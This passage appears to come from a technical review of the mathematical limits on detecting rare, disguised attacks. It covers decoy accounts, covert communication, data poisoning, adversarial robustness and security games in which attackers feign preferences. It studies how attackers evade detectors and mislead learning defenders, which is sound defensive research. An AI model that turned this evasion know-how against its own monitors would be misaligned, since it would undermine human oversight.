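Now suppose the defender sets up a decoy account that no employee has any reason to use. About one harmless event in a million touches it by accident, and every attack touches it. The ratio Q/P for an event involving the decoy is a million, and D is also about a million. A million harmless events would produce one contact on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4 per cent. An alarm set at five contacts would therefore detect five attacks, with very few false alarms.

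With five attacks in a million events, the encryption and decoy examples have surprisingly similar total variation distances per event, 2.5 in a million and 5 in a million. Yet over the whole log, encryption hides the attacks almost completely, while the decoy exposes them. Kontorovich (2024) proved in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that this kind of gap is unavoidable. If we know only the total variation distance of each event, the upper and lower limits on what n events reveal must differ by a factor of about √n in the worst case. Five attacks are detectable when they do something that harmless events almost never do, but a feature that is merely more common among attacks is much less useful.

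Prior knowledge can help a defender choose which distinctive feature to record, but it can't create a distinction after the recording is made. *Tight Lower Bound for Linear Sketches of Moments* (2013) cites a general property of the chi-square distance, known as data processing, which implies that no transformation of the records, including an embedding, can increase D. A well-trained embedding may make an existing difference much easier to find from a few examples, but it can't separate attacks from harmless events that look identical in the log. The decoy account avoids this limit by adding something new to the log.

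Disguise, by contrast, lowers D. If only one attack in 1,000 touches the decoy, and the attacks otherwise look harmless, D falls from a million to about 1. The earlier limit then applies again, and 100 attacks in a million events are nearly undetectable. If attacks follow P exactly, D is zero and no amount of data will help. The theorem doesn't establish how close to zero a real attacker can bring D. Some purposes may be impossible to achieve while looking entirely ordinary, since an intruder who wants to copy a database has to move the data, and a scanner has to contact machines to find out which ones respond.

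A similar limit applies to *covert communication*, in which a sender tries to keep an eavesdropper from noticing that a message exists. According to the *square-root law*, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a noisy channel. A hundred times as many channel uses allow only ten times as many hidden bits, so the number of hidden bits per use shrinks towards zero as n grows. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states the condition for covertness in the same terms as above, with the eavesdropper's two error rates adding up to at least 1 − ε for some small ε.

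The law was first worked out for Gaussian noise, and *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the upper limit to additive noise in general. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) says the law resembles an older one about hiding messages in ordinary files because both use the mathematics of hypothesis testing. It also notes that covert communication is impossible if the eavesdropper's channel has no noise. For a network defender, the equivalent of noise is the ordinary variation in harmless traffic, so making that traffic more predictable makes attacks harder to hide.

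### Attacks with slightly raised scores

Many detectors give each event a suspicion score instead of looking for one distinctive feature. Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that attacks have the same spread but a mean of μ. The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how large μ must be before any test can tell that attacks are present. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, restate his result using two exponents. The number of attacks among n events is n^(1 − β), and the shift is μ = √(2r ln n). As n grows, the error rates of the best test add up to nearly 0 if r is above the following boundary, and nearly 1 if it is below:

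- for β between ½ and ¾, r = β − ½
- for β between ¾ and 1, r = (1 − √(1 − β))²

With a million events and β = ¾, there are about 32 attacks, and the boundary is at r = ¼, a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations. With 100 attacks the required shift falls to 2.1, and with five it rises to 3.5.

This agrees with the chi-square calculation for 32 or more attacks. The chi-square distance between the two score distributions is e^(μ²) − 1 (here e is the constant 2.718, not the attack share), or about 1,000 for a shift of 2.6. Multiplying this by the million events and by the square of the attack share for 32 attacks gives roughly 1, where detection starts to become possible. For fewer attacks, the chi-square distance overstates how detectable they are, because much of it comes from extremely high scores that a handful of attacks will probably not produce.

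With a shift of 2.6, about 4,300 of the million harmless events would still score higher than the average attack. A defender could hope to learn that the log contains attacks without being able to say which events they are. Donoho and Jin treat detecting the presence of attacks and identifying them as separate problems, and identifying them requires a larger shift.

Donoho and Jin's method, *higher criticism*, doesn't need to know how many attacks there are or how far their scores have moved. At each possible threshold, it compares the number of events above the threshold with the number expected from harmless events alone, divides the excess by its standard deviation, and keeps the largest result. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, until a senior colleague points out that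 chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5. They proved that, as n grows, higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, just as a test with full knowledge of the attacks would. Checking only the highest score works equally well when there are about 32 attacks or fewer in a million events, but worse when there are more.

This is encouraging for zero-shot detection in the anomaly-detection sense, because a defender with no examples of attacks loses nothing in the limit. But approaching that limit can take a very large number of events. In the example with 32 attacks and a shift of 2.6, we would expect about 32 harmless events above a threshold of 4, with a standard deviation of 5.6, and the attacks would add only about three. Other thresholds do little better, so at the boundary a million events are far too few for reliable detection.

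One of Donoho and Jin's examples has 1,000 attacks in a million events and a shift of about 1.2. It lies in the region where detection succeeds given enough events, but the expected excess at the best threshold is only 1.64 standard deviations, below the approximate alarm level of 2.29. With ten billion events and the same exponents, the excess is 2.29, still below the alarm level of 2.50. Donoho and Jin suggested bioweapons surveillance and covert-signal detection as applications, but they leave open whether either is realistic at practical sample sizes.

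### The chance that the next attack is new

So far the attacks have all come from one fixed distribution, but the next attack may be of a new type. If a team has recorded 200 incidents and seen 12 types exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack is of a new type is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

The method works because an incident chosen at random from the 200 has exactly a 12 in 200 chance of being the only one of its type. If the next incident is like a randomly chosen past one, which is what exchangeability means here, it should have about the same chance of being a new type. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s.

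Even a random sample of 200 incidents that no attacker has manipulated doesn't give a very precise estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that with n incidents, the estimate's expected squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case. For 200 incidents, this corresponds to an error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6 per cent estimate itself. If the true chance is tiny, the estimate can also be wrong by a large factor even when it is close in absolute terms. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that, without assumptions about the source of the data, no estimator of this chance can be reliably accurate in relative terms.

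The estimate is far worse against an attacker who holds a new method in reserve. If the attacker has decided to use it tomorrow, the true chance of seeing a new type is 100 per cent, but the formula still gives 6 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if the log has grown to 2,000 incidents with the same 12 types seen once. The argument about setting aside one incident no longer works, because the next incident isn't like a random past one.

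The number can still help a defender who faces thousands of unrelated offenders, such as the senders of mass phishing emails, if their mix of methods changes slowly. No single offender then has much influence on the result. For one determined opponent, the number measures how varied past attacks were but is little help in predicting future ones.

### Samples that someone else has selected

An opponent who controls which evidence the defender sees can mislead the defender without faking any of it. But economists and computer scientists have found that selection sometimes makes a small sample more informative.

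*When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gives the example of a department chair deciding whether to interview a job candidate. A colleague who wants the candidate to succeed chooses which papers the chair reads. Suppose the candidate has 50 papers and the chair reads one. If 5 per cent of a strong candidate's papers are excellent and only 0.5 per cent of a weak candidate's are, the colleague can find an excellent paper for 92 per cent of strong candidates and 22 per cent of weak ones. The colleague's search helps the chair in this case, because a single paper chosen at random would almost always be unremarkable and would tell the chair very little.

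The result reverses if excellent papers are common. If they make up 95 per cent of a strong candidate's work and 5 per cent of a weak candidate's, the colleague can find an excellent paper for nearly every strong candidate and for 92 per cent of weak ones. A randomly chosen paper would have separated the two groups well. The chair can recover much of the lost information by adding an irrelevant requirement, such as that the paper's 42nd letter be a vowel, which leaves the colleague fewer papers to choose from. If one paper in 20 meets the requirement, more than 90 per cent of strong candidates still pass but only 12 per cent of weak ones do. The chair should announce the requirement shortly before the decision, so that nobody can write papers to fit it.

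Zhang and colleagues show that when a sender has a very large hidden supply, the result depends on the largest likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the most telling sample is from a good source than from a bad one. Similarly, in the decoy account, one very distinctive kind of event mattered far more than the average difference.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies the same question for measurements. Each observation equals an unknown quantity plus random noise. A sender draws k observations and shows the evaluator the n highest. The evaluator knows k and corrects for the upward bias that selection creates. If the noise is normally distributed, selection helps the evaluator. The highest of ten draws has a standard deviation of about 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random draw, so the selected observation is more precise. As k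 grows without limit, even one selected observation reveals the unknown quantity exactly. With exponential noise, which has a heavier upper tail, selection hurts the evaluator, and the standard deviation of the highest of ten draws is about 1.24 instead of 1.

The benefit depends on how the selection works. Di Tillio and colleagues found that *truncation*, where the evaluator sees only observations above a fixed cutoff, harms the evaluator even when the noise is normal. A defender who learns about intruders from alerts is closer to this situation, because actions below the detector's threshold never enter the data.

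The defender may also not know how much the opponent has left out. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), finds that uncertainty about k tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected sample can still be better than a random one. Selection can also help an evaluator who doesn't suspect it but was initially strongly inclined to reject, because more of the extra acceptances may then be right than wrong. A defender has little reason to count on this, particularly against an opponent who can shape the defender's expectations over repeated encounters.

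Sometimes the amount of evidence is itself a clue. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), an agent seeking approval for a product chooses how many samples to submit, and an agent whose product is worse than the baseline does best by submitting the minimum, because a small sample leaves more room for a lucky result. If senders may disclose as much as they like, economic theory predicts *unraveling*. Those with the best evidence show all of it, which makes everyone else's silence suspicious, until nearly everyone discloses. This could help a regulator who receives test results from companies, but it is much less useful against an intruder, who hasn't asked for approval and whose silence looks the same as there being no intruder.

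All of these models assume that the sender can't alter or invent samples. *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* also covers senders who modify their samples, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for telling good senders from bad ones. In the extreme case, a bad sender can exactly reproduce the distribution of samples that a good one would send. D is then zero, and the evaluator can't tell the two apart with any number of samples.

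## Theorems on learning from few examples when an adversary interferes

Even when attacks leave a difference in the records, the defender must find it from a few samples. Learning theory gives conditions under which past tasks make this possible. It also gives limits on what any method can achieve once an attacker alters new cases or plants false examples, and some of those limits hold however much data the defender collects.

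### Ten patterns instead of a thousand features

Suppose a defender wants to predict how much damage an intrusion will do, using a weighted sum of 1,000 features of the traffic. Learning the weights from scratch takes on the order of 1,000 examples. But suppose the right weights in every past task were a mixture of the same ten patterns, each a fixed set of 1,000 weights. A defender who knew the patterns would only have to learn how much of each to use for the new task, which is ten numbers instead of 1,000.

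The defender doesn't know the patterns in advance, but Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, showed that past tasks can reveal them. Let there be T past tasks with n₁ examples each, and a new task with n₂ examples. With d features and k patterns, the expected extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is roughly the noise variance multiplied by

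kd / (n₁T) + k / n₂.

Errors in the learned patterns contribute kd/(n₁T), and the shortage of new examples contributes k/n₂. Learning from scratch would give d/n₂. With ten patterns (k), 1,000 features (d), 50 past tasks (T) of 2,000 examples each (n₁) and 50 new examples (n₂), the formula gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Learning from scratch gives 20, so the predictions would be useless. These figures leave out constants and a logarithmic factor.

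Earlier theory was less encouraging for a defender who has plenty of data on only a few attackers. If we assume only that tasks are drawn at random from some population, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past tasks, and more data on each task doesn't help. Du and colleagues assume instead that the past tasks are *diverse*, meaning that together they make substantial use of all ten patterns. Every example from every past task then helps to estimate the patterns. This would suit a team that has met only 50 intruders but has thousands of records from each.

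The theorem requires the number of new examples to be well above k, so it doesn't cover the team with three samples, even with ten patterns. It also requires the number of examples in each past task to be well above d.

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extended this kind of result to other models, including neural networks and logistic regression, which classifies cases instead of predicting a quantity. Its bound divides the error inherited from past tasks by a measure of how diverse those tasks were, so halving the diversity doubles the inherited error. Since that error shrinks with the square root of the amount of past data, the defender would need about four times as much past data to compensate.

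An attacker can exploit these conditions by choosing the new task. If the task must be a mixture of the ten patterns, the harm is limited. Du and colleagues' bound for any fixed mixture, however unfavourable, is at most k times the bound for a typical one, and here k is ten.

The attacker does better by relying on a difference that no past task used. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that half of the predictable variation in damage lies outside the ten patterns. The learner's embedding discarded that half before the first new example arrived, even though the records contain it, so no number of new examples will let the learner recover it. Ordinary regression on all 1,000 features would eventually find it, but if the noise is as large as the predictable variation, regression needs about 3,000 examples just to match the ten-pattern predictor.

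Du and colleagues also analyse learners without a fixed number of patterns, and they compare the effect to giving each feature an importance based on how useful it was in past tasks. If a feature has a tenth of the usual importance, its prior variance is a hundredth of the usual, and by the shrinkage formula the defender needs 100 times as many examples to learn as much about it. The defender can therefore still learn about an attacker who moves to a neglected feature, but three appearances are not enough.

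### One example for accuracy, fifty for robustness

Few-shot classifiers can work with fewer examples than these bounds require when two classes are so far apart that a crude estimate separates them. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which one example is enough, then let an adversary change each new case slightly.

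Each example in the model is a list of d numbers. The examples in one class average θ and those in the other average −θ, where θ's coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Each coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation σ that grows with the fourth root of d, so when d is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal.

A learner with one labelled example can multiply it by a new case, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. If the total is positive, the learner assigns the new case to the same class. The signal contributes about 1 for each of the d coordinates, or d in total. The noise partly cancels, and its sum has a standard deviation of about σ²√d. If σ² is a small enough multiple of √d, the signal outweighs the noise and the classifier is right at least 99 per cent of the time.

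Suppose the adversary can move each coordinate of a new case by up to ε. The learner's weights, taken from one example, are mostly noise, averaging about 0.8σ in size. By pushing each coordinate against its weight, the adversary can lower the total by about 0.8εσd. Since σ grows with d, this reduction eventually exceeds the signal. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the learner becomes safe when n reaches roughly ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

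The square root of d is 28 for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32, and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224, which contains 150,528 numbers. These figures show only how fast the requirement grows, and the actual number of examples also depends on the noise and on ε. At the largest image size, the noise can be set so that one example just gives 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered cases. If ε is then 0.5, half the typical size of a coordinate of θ, the classifier trained on one example gets essentially every altered case wrong. With 32 examples it gets about half of them right, and it needs about 50 to reach 99 per cent.

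No method can avoid the growth. Schmidt and colleagues proved this by considering what any learner could know after n examples. If θ is random and centred on zero, the learner's best estimate of it is a vector z. Given the examples seen so far, the next case from one class will be scattered around z, and the next from the other class around −z. With few noisy examples, z stays close to zero. If none of its coordinates exceeds ε in size, the adversary can subtract z from cases in the first class and add it to cases in the second. Both classes are then centred on zero with the same spread, so every classifier gets half of the cases wrong. The attack works as long as n is below some constant times ε²√d / log d.

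The logarithm weakens the theorem's limit at realistic sizes. In the case with 150,528 numbers, the proof rules out robust learning from one example, gives a weaker limit for two, and gives no useful limit for three or more. The averaging rule needs about 50 examples, and the theorem leaves open whether a better method could need far fewer.

The adversary in this proof needs to know z, which depends on the training examples but not on the defender's classifier. An intruder who knows which of its samples the defender has captured could therefore work out a similar shift without probing the defence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubted that network attackers have to keep their changes small. If they are right, 50 examples would no longer protect the defender. The lower limit would still apply, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones.

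The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every coordinate is either 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. In their experiments, a similar step greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on small colour photographs. This is a reason to record yes-or-no facts where possible. An intruder can't slightly alter whether a connection touched a decoy account, but can avoid the account altogether.

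### Extra examples without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the same model, most of the extra examples don't need labels if the learner uses *self-training*. The learner trains on its few labelled examples, uses the result to guess labels for a large unlabelled collection, then averages again over that collection using the guessed labels. If right guesses outnumber wrong ones by a fixed margin, the average still points towards θ while the noise cancels out. The guarantee for self-training requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the guarantee for labelled data requires labelled ones, but both requirements grow at the same rate.

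*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion. Carmon and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 images to 73,000 labelled ones. Using the true labels of the added images instead of guessed ones raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves.

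Unlabelled data helps when there are too few analysts to label it. It helps much less when the attacks themselves are scarce, because an intruder who appears three times doesn't leave many unlabelled attacks either. The two classes in the model are equally common and mirror images of each other, so an unlabelled case from either class helps to locate both. But real harmless traffic may reveal almost nothing about an attack.

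Carmon and colleagues calculated how much more unlabelled data a learner needs when some of it carries no signal. If only a share α of the data is relevant, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant cases, and therefore 1/α² times as many cases in total, as it would if all the data were relevant. If one case in 100 is relevant, it needs 10,000 times as many cases. Carmon and colleagues assume that the relevant cases are genuine, but an attacker who can write to the defender's logs could add cases designed to mislead the self-training.

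### How much false data a learner can tolerate

When the training data contain false examples, collecting more examples may just add more false ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. Random labelling mistakes are benign, and given enough data, some learners can cope with them even when nearly half the labels are wrong.

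In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a much harsher case, in which each training example has some probability of coming from an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learner's current state, and who can submit anything. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the adversary's share of the examples is less than ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 9.1 per cent, and more data or computing power does not raise it.

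The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose a defender has noticed logins at odd hours and transfers of odd file types. One indicates an attack and the other is harmless, but the defender doesn't know which. Suppose the odd logins indicate an attack. They appear in 10 of every 100 genuine attacks, and odd files appear in 10 of every 100 genuine harmless cases. The adversary adds 10 false examples with odd files to every 100 labelled attacks, and 10 with odd logins to every 100 labelled harmless cases.

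Each set now contains equal numbers of odd logins and odd files. If the odd files were the bad sign, the adversary could produce the same two sets by swapping its false examples. The defender can only guess which sign is bad, and a wrong guess would misclassify 10 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of harmless cases. The false examples make up 10 of every 110 examples, or 9.1 per cent.

This is a worst case, and many real problems should be less fragile. Kearns and Li also show that a learner who picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample succeeds if the share of false examples is below ε/4, or 2.5 per cent here. That result applies to many families of rules, though finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

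Detectors that train only on harmless records can be far more vulnerable to false data than detectors that also train on malicious ones, although the base-rate arithmetic seemed to favour them. Suppose normal traffic includes 100 unusual behaviours, each making up 0.1 per cent of records, and the attacker's method is another behaviour that never occurs in normal traffic. With clean training data, the defender could flag the new behaviour alone. If the attacker plants it in that data at the same rate as the others, the defender sees 101 equally rare behaviours and can't tell which is malicious. Flagging all of them would catch the attack but also flag 10 per cent of harmless records. Kearns and Li prove a general version of this for learners that use only one kind of example. For rules with 101 yes-or-no features and a target error of 10 per cent, such a learner can tolerate less than 0.1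 per cent false examples if it has to succeed more than about 99 per cent of the time.

False examples also increase the amount of data a learner needs when their share is below the Kearns–Li limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + v/Δ examples, where ε is the target error, Δ is the gap between the limit and the actual share of false examples, and v is the *VC dimension* of the family of rules, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. With a target error of 10 per cent and a gap of one percentage point, the learner needs about 1,000 + 100v examples. With a gap of 0.1 percentage points, it needs about 100,000 + 1,000v.

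These results concern large samples, where the proportion of false samples stays close to its average. A support set of three is too small for that. If 9 per cent of the available samples are false, the set has about a 25 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a single false sample makes up a third of the set.

### When one source in five is hostile

A defender can limit the damage by tracking which samples came from the same source. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, considered a learner who receives a batch of observations from each of many sources and wants to know how often each of several outcomes occurs. For example, companies might pool their records to estimate how common different attack methods are. An attacker may control some of the companies, which can coordinate their false reports after seeing all the honest ones.

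If a share ε of the sources is hostile and each source sends b observations, no method can reliably bring the error below ε/√(2b), even with an unlimited number of sources. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true frequencies. With 20 per cent of sources hostile, the limit is 0.14 for one observation per source, about 0.08 for three and 0.014 for 100.

Batches help because a hostile source has to resemble an honest one. Suppose the true frequency of some method is 50 per cent and a fifth of the sources are hostile. Most honest batches of 100 will contain between 40 and 60 cases of the method, so a hostile batch reporting 100 would stand out. If every hostile source reports 60, the overall average moves from 50 to 52 per cent. With one observation per source, a hostile report can't be told apart from an honest one, so the hostile sources can all report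 the method and move the average to 60 per cent.

Differences between honest sources can cancel this benefit. If their true distributions differ by up to η from the one the defender wants to learn, the limit rises by 2η. In the example with 100 observations, an η of 0.05 would raise it from 0.014 to 0.114. Longer batches don't reduce this increase.

Qiao and Valiant give a method that comes within a constant factor of the limit, but they prove this only when fewer than one source in 900 is hostile. They think the requirement can be relaxed slightly. The limit still applies when 20 per cent of sources are hostile, but their proof doesn't show that the method comes close to it. The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, a problem that *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) addresses.

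When half or more of the sources are hostile, they can imitate a complete honest population with a different distribution, and no method can tell which population is real. Qiao and Valiant mention two possible responses from earlier work, which are to return a short list of candidate answers or to use a small amount of verified data. A few trustworthy samples may therefore be valuable even when far too few to learn from directly, because the learner can use them to choose between candidates. It is also important to stop an attacker from posing as many sources by opening new accounts, since that would raise the hostile share without the attacker compromising anyone.

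### False cases in the archive of past tasks

A few-shot learner also depends on its archive of past tasks, which an attacker may have helped to create. In *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) assume that every genuine task belongs to one of a limited number of types, each with its own linear rule. The adversary can inspect the whole archive and replace some tasks with anything it likes.

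The method looks for patterns that the types share, groups the larger past tasks by type, and then assigns the smaller ones to those groups to refine the estimates. It uses a new task's few examples to work out which known type fits best. Past tasks can be very small, because their minimum size grows only with the logarithm of the number of types, while an earlier method needed some tasks whose size grew with its square root. However, the method needs many more past tasks.

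To keep the error below ε, the share of false tasks can't be much more than ε divided by the number of types, because the adversary can aim all the false tasks at one type. An adversary who wants to hide one method has good reason to do this. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 tasks, with 50 from each of 20 types. If the adversary replaces ten tasks from other types with fakes aimed at a single type, only 1 per cent of the archive is false, but about a sixth of the tasks that seem to belong to the targeted type are fakes.

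Kong and colleagues show that their method tolerates nearly as large a share of false tasks as any method could, but only for very small values of ε. With ten types, the tolerable share is on the order of one task in 10,000, ignoring constants. Some earlier methods tolerated only about one in 100 million. The new task must also belong to a known type, and its examples must be genuine. The theorem therefore does not cover the decoy at (14, 1) in the earlier example, which the intruder planted in the support set.

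### Declining to answer

These limits apply to learners that have to classify every case. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the learner abstain, which allows a guarantee against attackers who aren't restricted to small changes. The learner receives labelled training examples from an ordinary distribution and a batch of unlabelled test cases. An adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner may have chosen any or all of the test cases. For families of rules with bounded VC dimension, the learner makes few errors on the test cases and rarely abstains on cases from the ordinary distribution.

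A rule with a single threshold shows why abstaining helps. Suppose every training case with a score below 3 was harmless, every case above 7 was an attack, and almost none fell in between. The true threshold could be anywhere from 3 to 7, so an adversary who sends only cases with a score of 5 could cause a learner that cannot abstain to be wrong every time. A learner that abstains between 3 and 7 avoids those errors and gives up very little, because ordinary cases rarely fall there.

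The guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on the attacker's cases, so someone still has to handle the cases it abstains on. An abstention can serve as an alarm, but if attacks are rare, most of these alarms may be false.

Three examples are too few even when the learner can abstain. Many rules fit so little data and give different answers on most new cases, so a cautious learner would have to abstain on most of them. The main guarantee also assumes that the training labels are correct and that a single rule in the family gives the right answer for every test case. No such rule exists if an intruder with a stolen password produces exactly the same record as the employee whose password it is. Nothing would lead the learner to abstain on the intruder's record, because the many similar records it has seen were all harmless.

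## Game models and simulations of attackers who mislead a learning defender

Many of the theorems so far assume an adversary who does whatever harms the learner most. Real attackers have their own aims, and they usually have to give something up to mislead a defender. Game models give the attacker a payoff, so we can work out when a deception benefits the attacker overall and what the defender could do about it.

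### One guard and two targets

In a *security game*, the defender has too few guards or patrols to protect every target. The defender chooses a *coverage*, the probability of protecting each target. The attacker learns these probabilities before deciding where to strike, but doesn't know where the guards will be on the day. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, list Los Angeles airport and the Federal Air Marshal Service among the users of scheduling systems based on such games.

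Suppose one guard protects a laboratory worth 10 to the attacker and an archive worth 5. Losing either would hurt the defender equally, and the attacker gets nothing if the guard is there. If the guard spends two thirds of the time at the laboratory and the rest at the archive, the attacker gains 3.33 on average from striking either the laboratory (10 × 1/3) or the archive (5 × 2/3). Any other split would let the attacker gain more. When two targets are equally attractive, theorists usually assume that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer, here the better-guarded laboratory, because the defender could make the attacker prefer it by guarding it very slightly less.

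A defender who doesn't know how much an attacker values each target can infer this from its attacks. When the guard's time is split equally, the attacker chooses the laboratory, where it expects 5 instead of 2.5. The defender raises the laboratory's coverage to 3/4, and the attacker switches to the archive. When the defender lowers the coverage to 5/8, the attacker returns to the laboratory. After these three attacks, the defender knows that the best coverage for the laboratory is between 5/8 and 3/4. Each further attack halves the range, so ten attacks in total narrow it to about a thousandth. Three observations are enough to be useful here because there are only two targets, the defender chooses each test, and the attacker responds honestly.

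A defender with more targets must observe more attacks to learn a good commitment. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, gave the first algorithm for learning one from an opponent's responses, but it can be very inefficient. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, gave an algorithm that starts with no information about the attacker. The number of observations it needs grows with the number of targets to the power of 6.5. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) lowered the power to 3, and Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, lowered it to about 1. Doubling the number of targets therefore multiplies the guaranteed number of observations by about 90 with the 2014 algorithm, 8 with the 2019 one and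 a little over 2 with the 2022 one.

Earlier methods solved a separate problem for each target, working out which coverages would lead the attacker to choose it. In the latest improvement, Haghtalab and colleagues showed that all these problems have the same solution if the defender never uses more coverage than necessary, so the defender has to solve only one. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) studies the same question using the PAC (probably approximately correct) framework, a standard way to work out sample complexity.

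The defender in these models learns only by observing attacks on its targets. In the example with the laboratory and the archive, about half of the attacks that teach the defender something also succeed. A peer reviewer of *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* warned that such losses could make the approach unworkable in some settings. It seems better suited to poaching, where small losses happen anyway, than to airports, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

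### Pretending to want the archive

Suppose the attacker plans ahead and acts as though the laboratory were worth 5 and the archive 10. When the guard's time is split equally, the attacker strikes the archive, giving up half the payoff it could have expected. When the defender cuts the laboratory's coverage to 1/4, the attacker strikes the laboratory, as an attacker who really held the false values would. When the defender raises that coverage to 3/8, the attacker returns to the archive.

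Over these three attacks, the attacker earns 11.9 on average by pretending, compared with 12.5 by responding honestly, so it loses very little. The defender then covers the laboratory a third of the time and the archive two thirds. A strike on the laboratory now earns the attacker 6.67, twice what an honest attacker could expect. The defender has as many observations as before, but they are misleading.

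That strike may reveal the pretence, but this hardly matters to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Gan and colleagues study an attacker who instead keeps up the pretence indefinitely. If this attacker pretended the two values were swapped, it would have to keep striking the well-guarded archive and would earn only 1.67 each time. It does better by pretending to value both targets equally. The defender then splits the guard's time equally, and the attacker strikes the laboratory and earns 5. Its behaviour cannot expose the lie, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could act in the same way.

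The attacker can earn at most 5 here from any lie it keeps up. Even if the defender knows nothing about the attacker, it can limit the chance of a successful strike to one half by splitting the guard's time equally. Whatever it learns, it won't choose a coverage that it expects to do worse. The guard must therefore spend at least half the time at the target the attacker strikes, which limits the attacker to half of 10, or 5.

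Gan and colleagues prove more generally that the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to its *maximin* coverage, which limits the damage from the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated this coverage before the first attack, so it learns nothing useful from the attacks it suffers.

The defender can respond by not always using the coverage that looks best. Suppose it has been misled into believing that the attacker values both targets equally, but it covers the archive 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. An attacker with those values would strike the archive, so the real attacker must do the same to keep up the pretence. This earns it only 2.55, less than the 3.33 it could get by acting honestly, so the deception is no longer worthwhile.

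However, if the defender made the same cut after learning the true values, an honest attacker would switch from the laboratory to the archive, where the guard spends only about a third of the time. Gan and colleagues therefore have the defender commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that assigns a coverage to every set of values the attacker might appear to have. They give an efficient method for computing the policy that is best by their measure, and a rougher one for when the defender can't list the possible attackers. In randomly generated games, the defender did significantly better with either method than by ignoring the manipulation.

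Their analysis assumes that the attacker knows the policy, either because the defender announces it or through long experience. It also leaves out losses during the learning period, on the grounds that the defender will use the learned coverage for much longer. Neither assumption fits an intruder who appears only three times. A defender facing such an intruder might do better to choose coverage that works reasonably well against a range of plausible attackers, without trying to learn from their behaviour. Gan and colleagues note that such methods are immune to manipulation but give weaker protection.

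### Learning slowly on purpose

An attacker accepts a poor strike now because it expects the defender to act on what it sees. Haghtalab and colleagues make this less attractive by having the defender wait D rounds before using each observation. They assume that the attacker *discounts* the future, so a gain in the next round is worth only γ times as much as the same gain now, where γ is less than 1. If no round can earn more than 1, everything the attacker could gain from D rounds ahead onwards is worth at most

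γᴰ / (1 − γ)

today. It would therefore never give up more than this on a single misleading strike. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds reduces the limit to about 0.05. A more patient attacker with a γ of 0.99 would require a delay of about 750 rounds.

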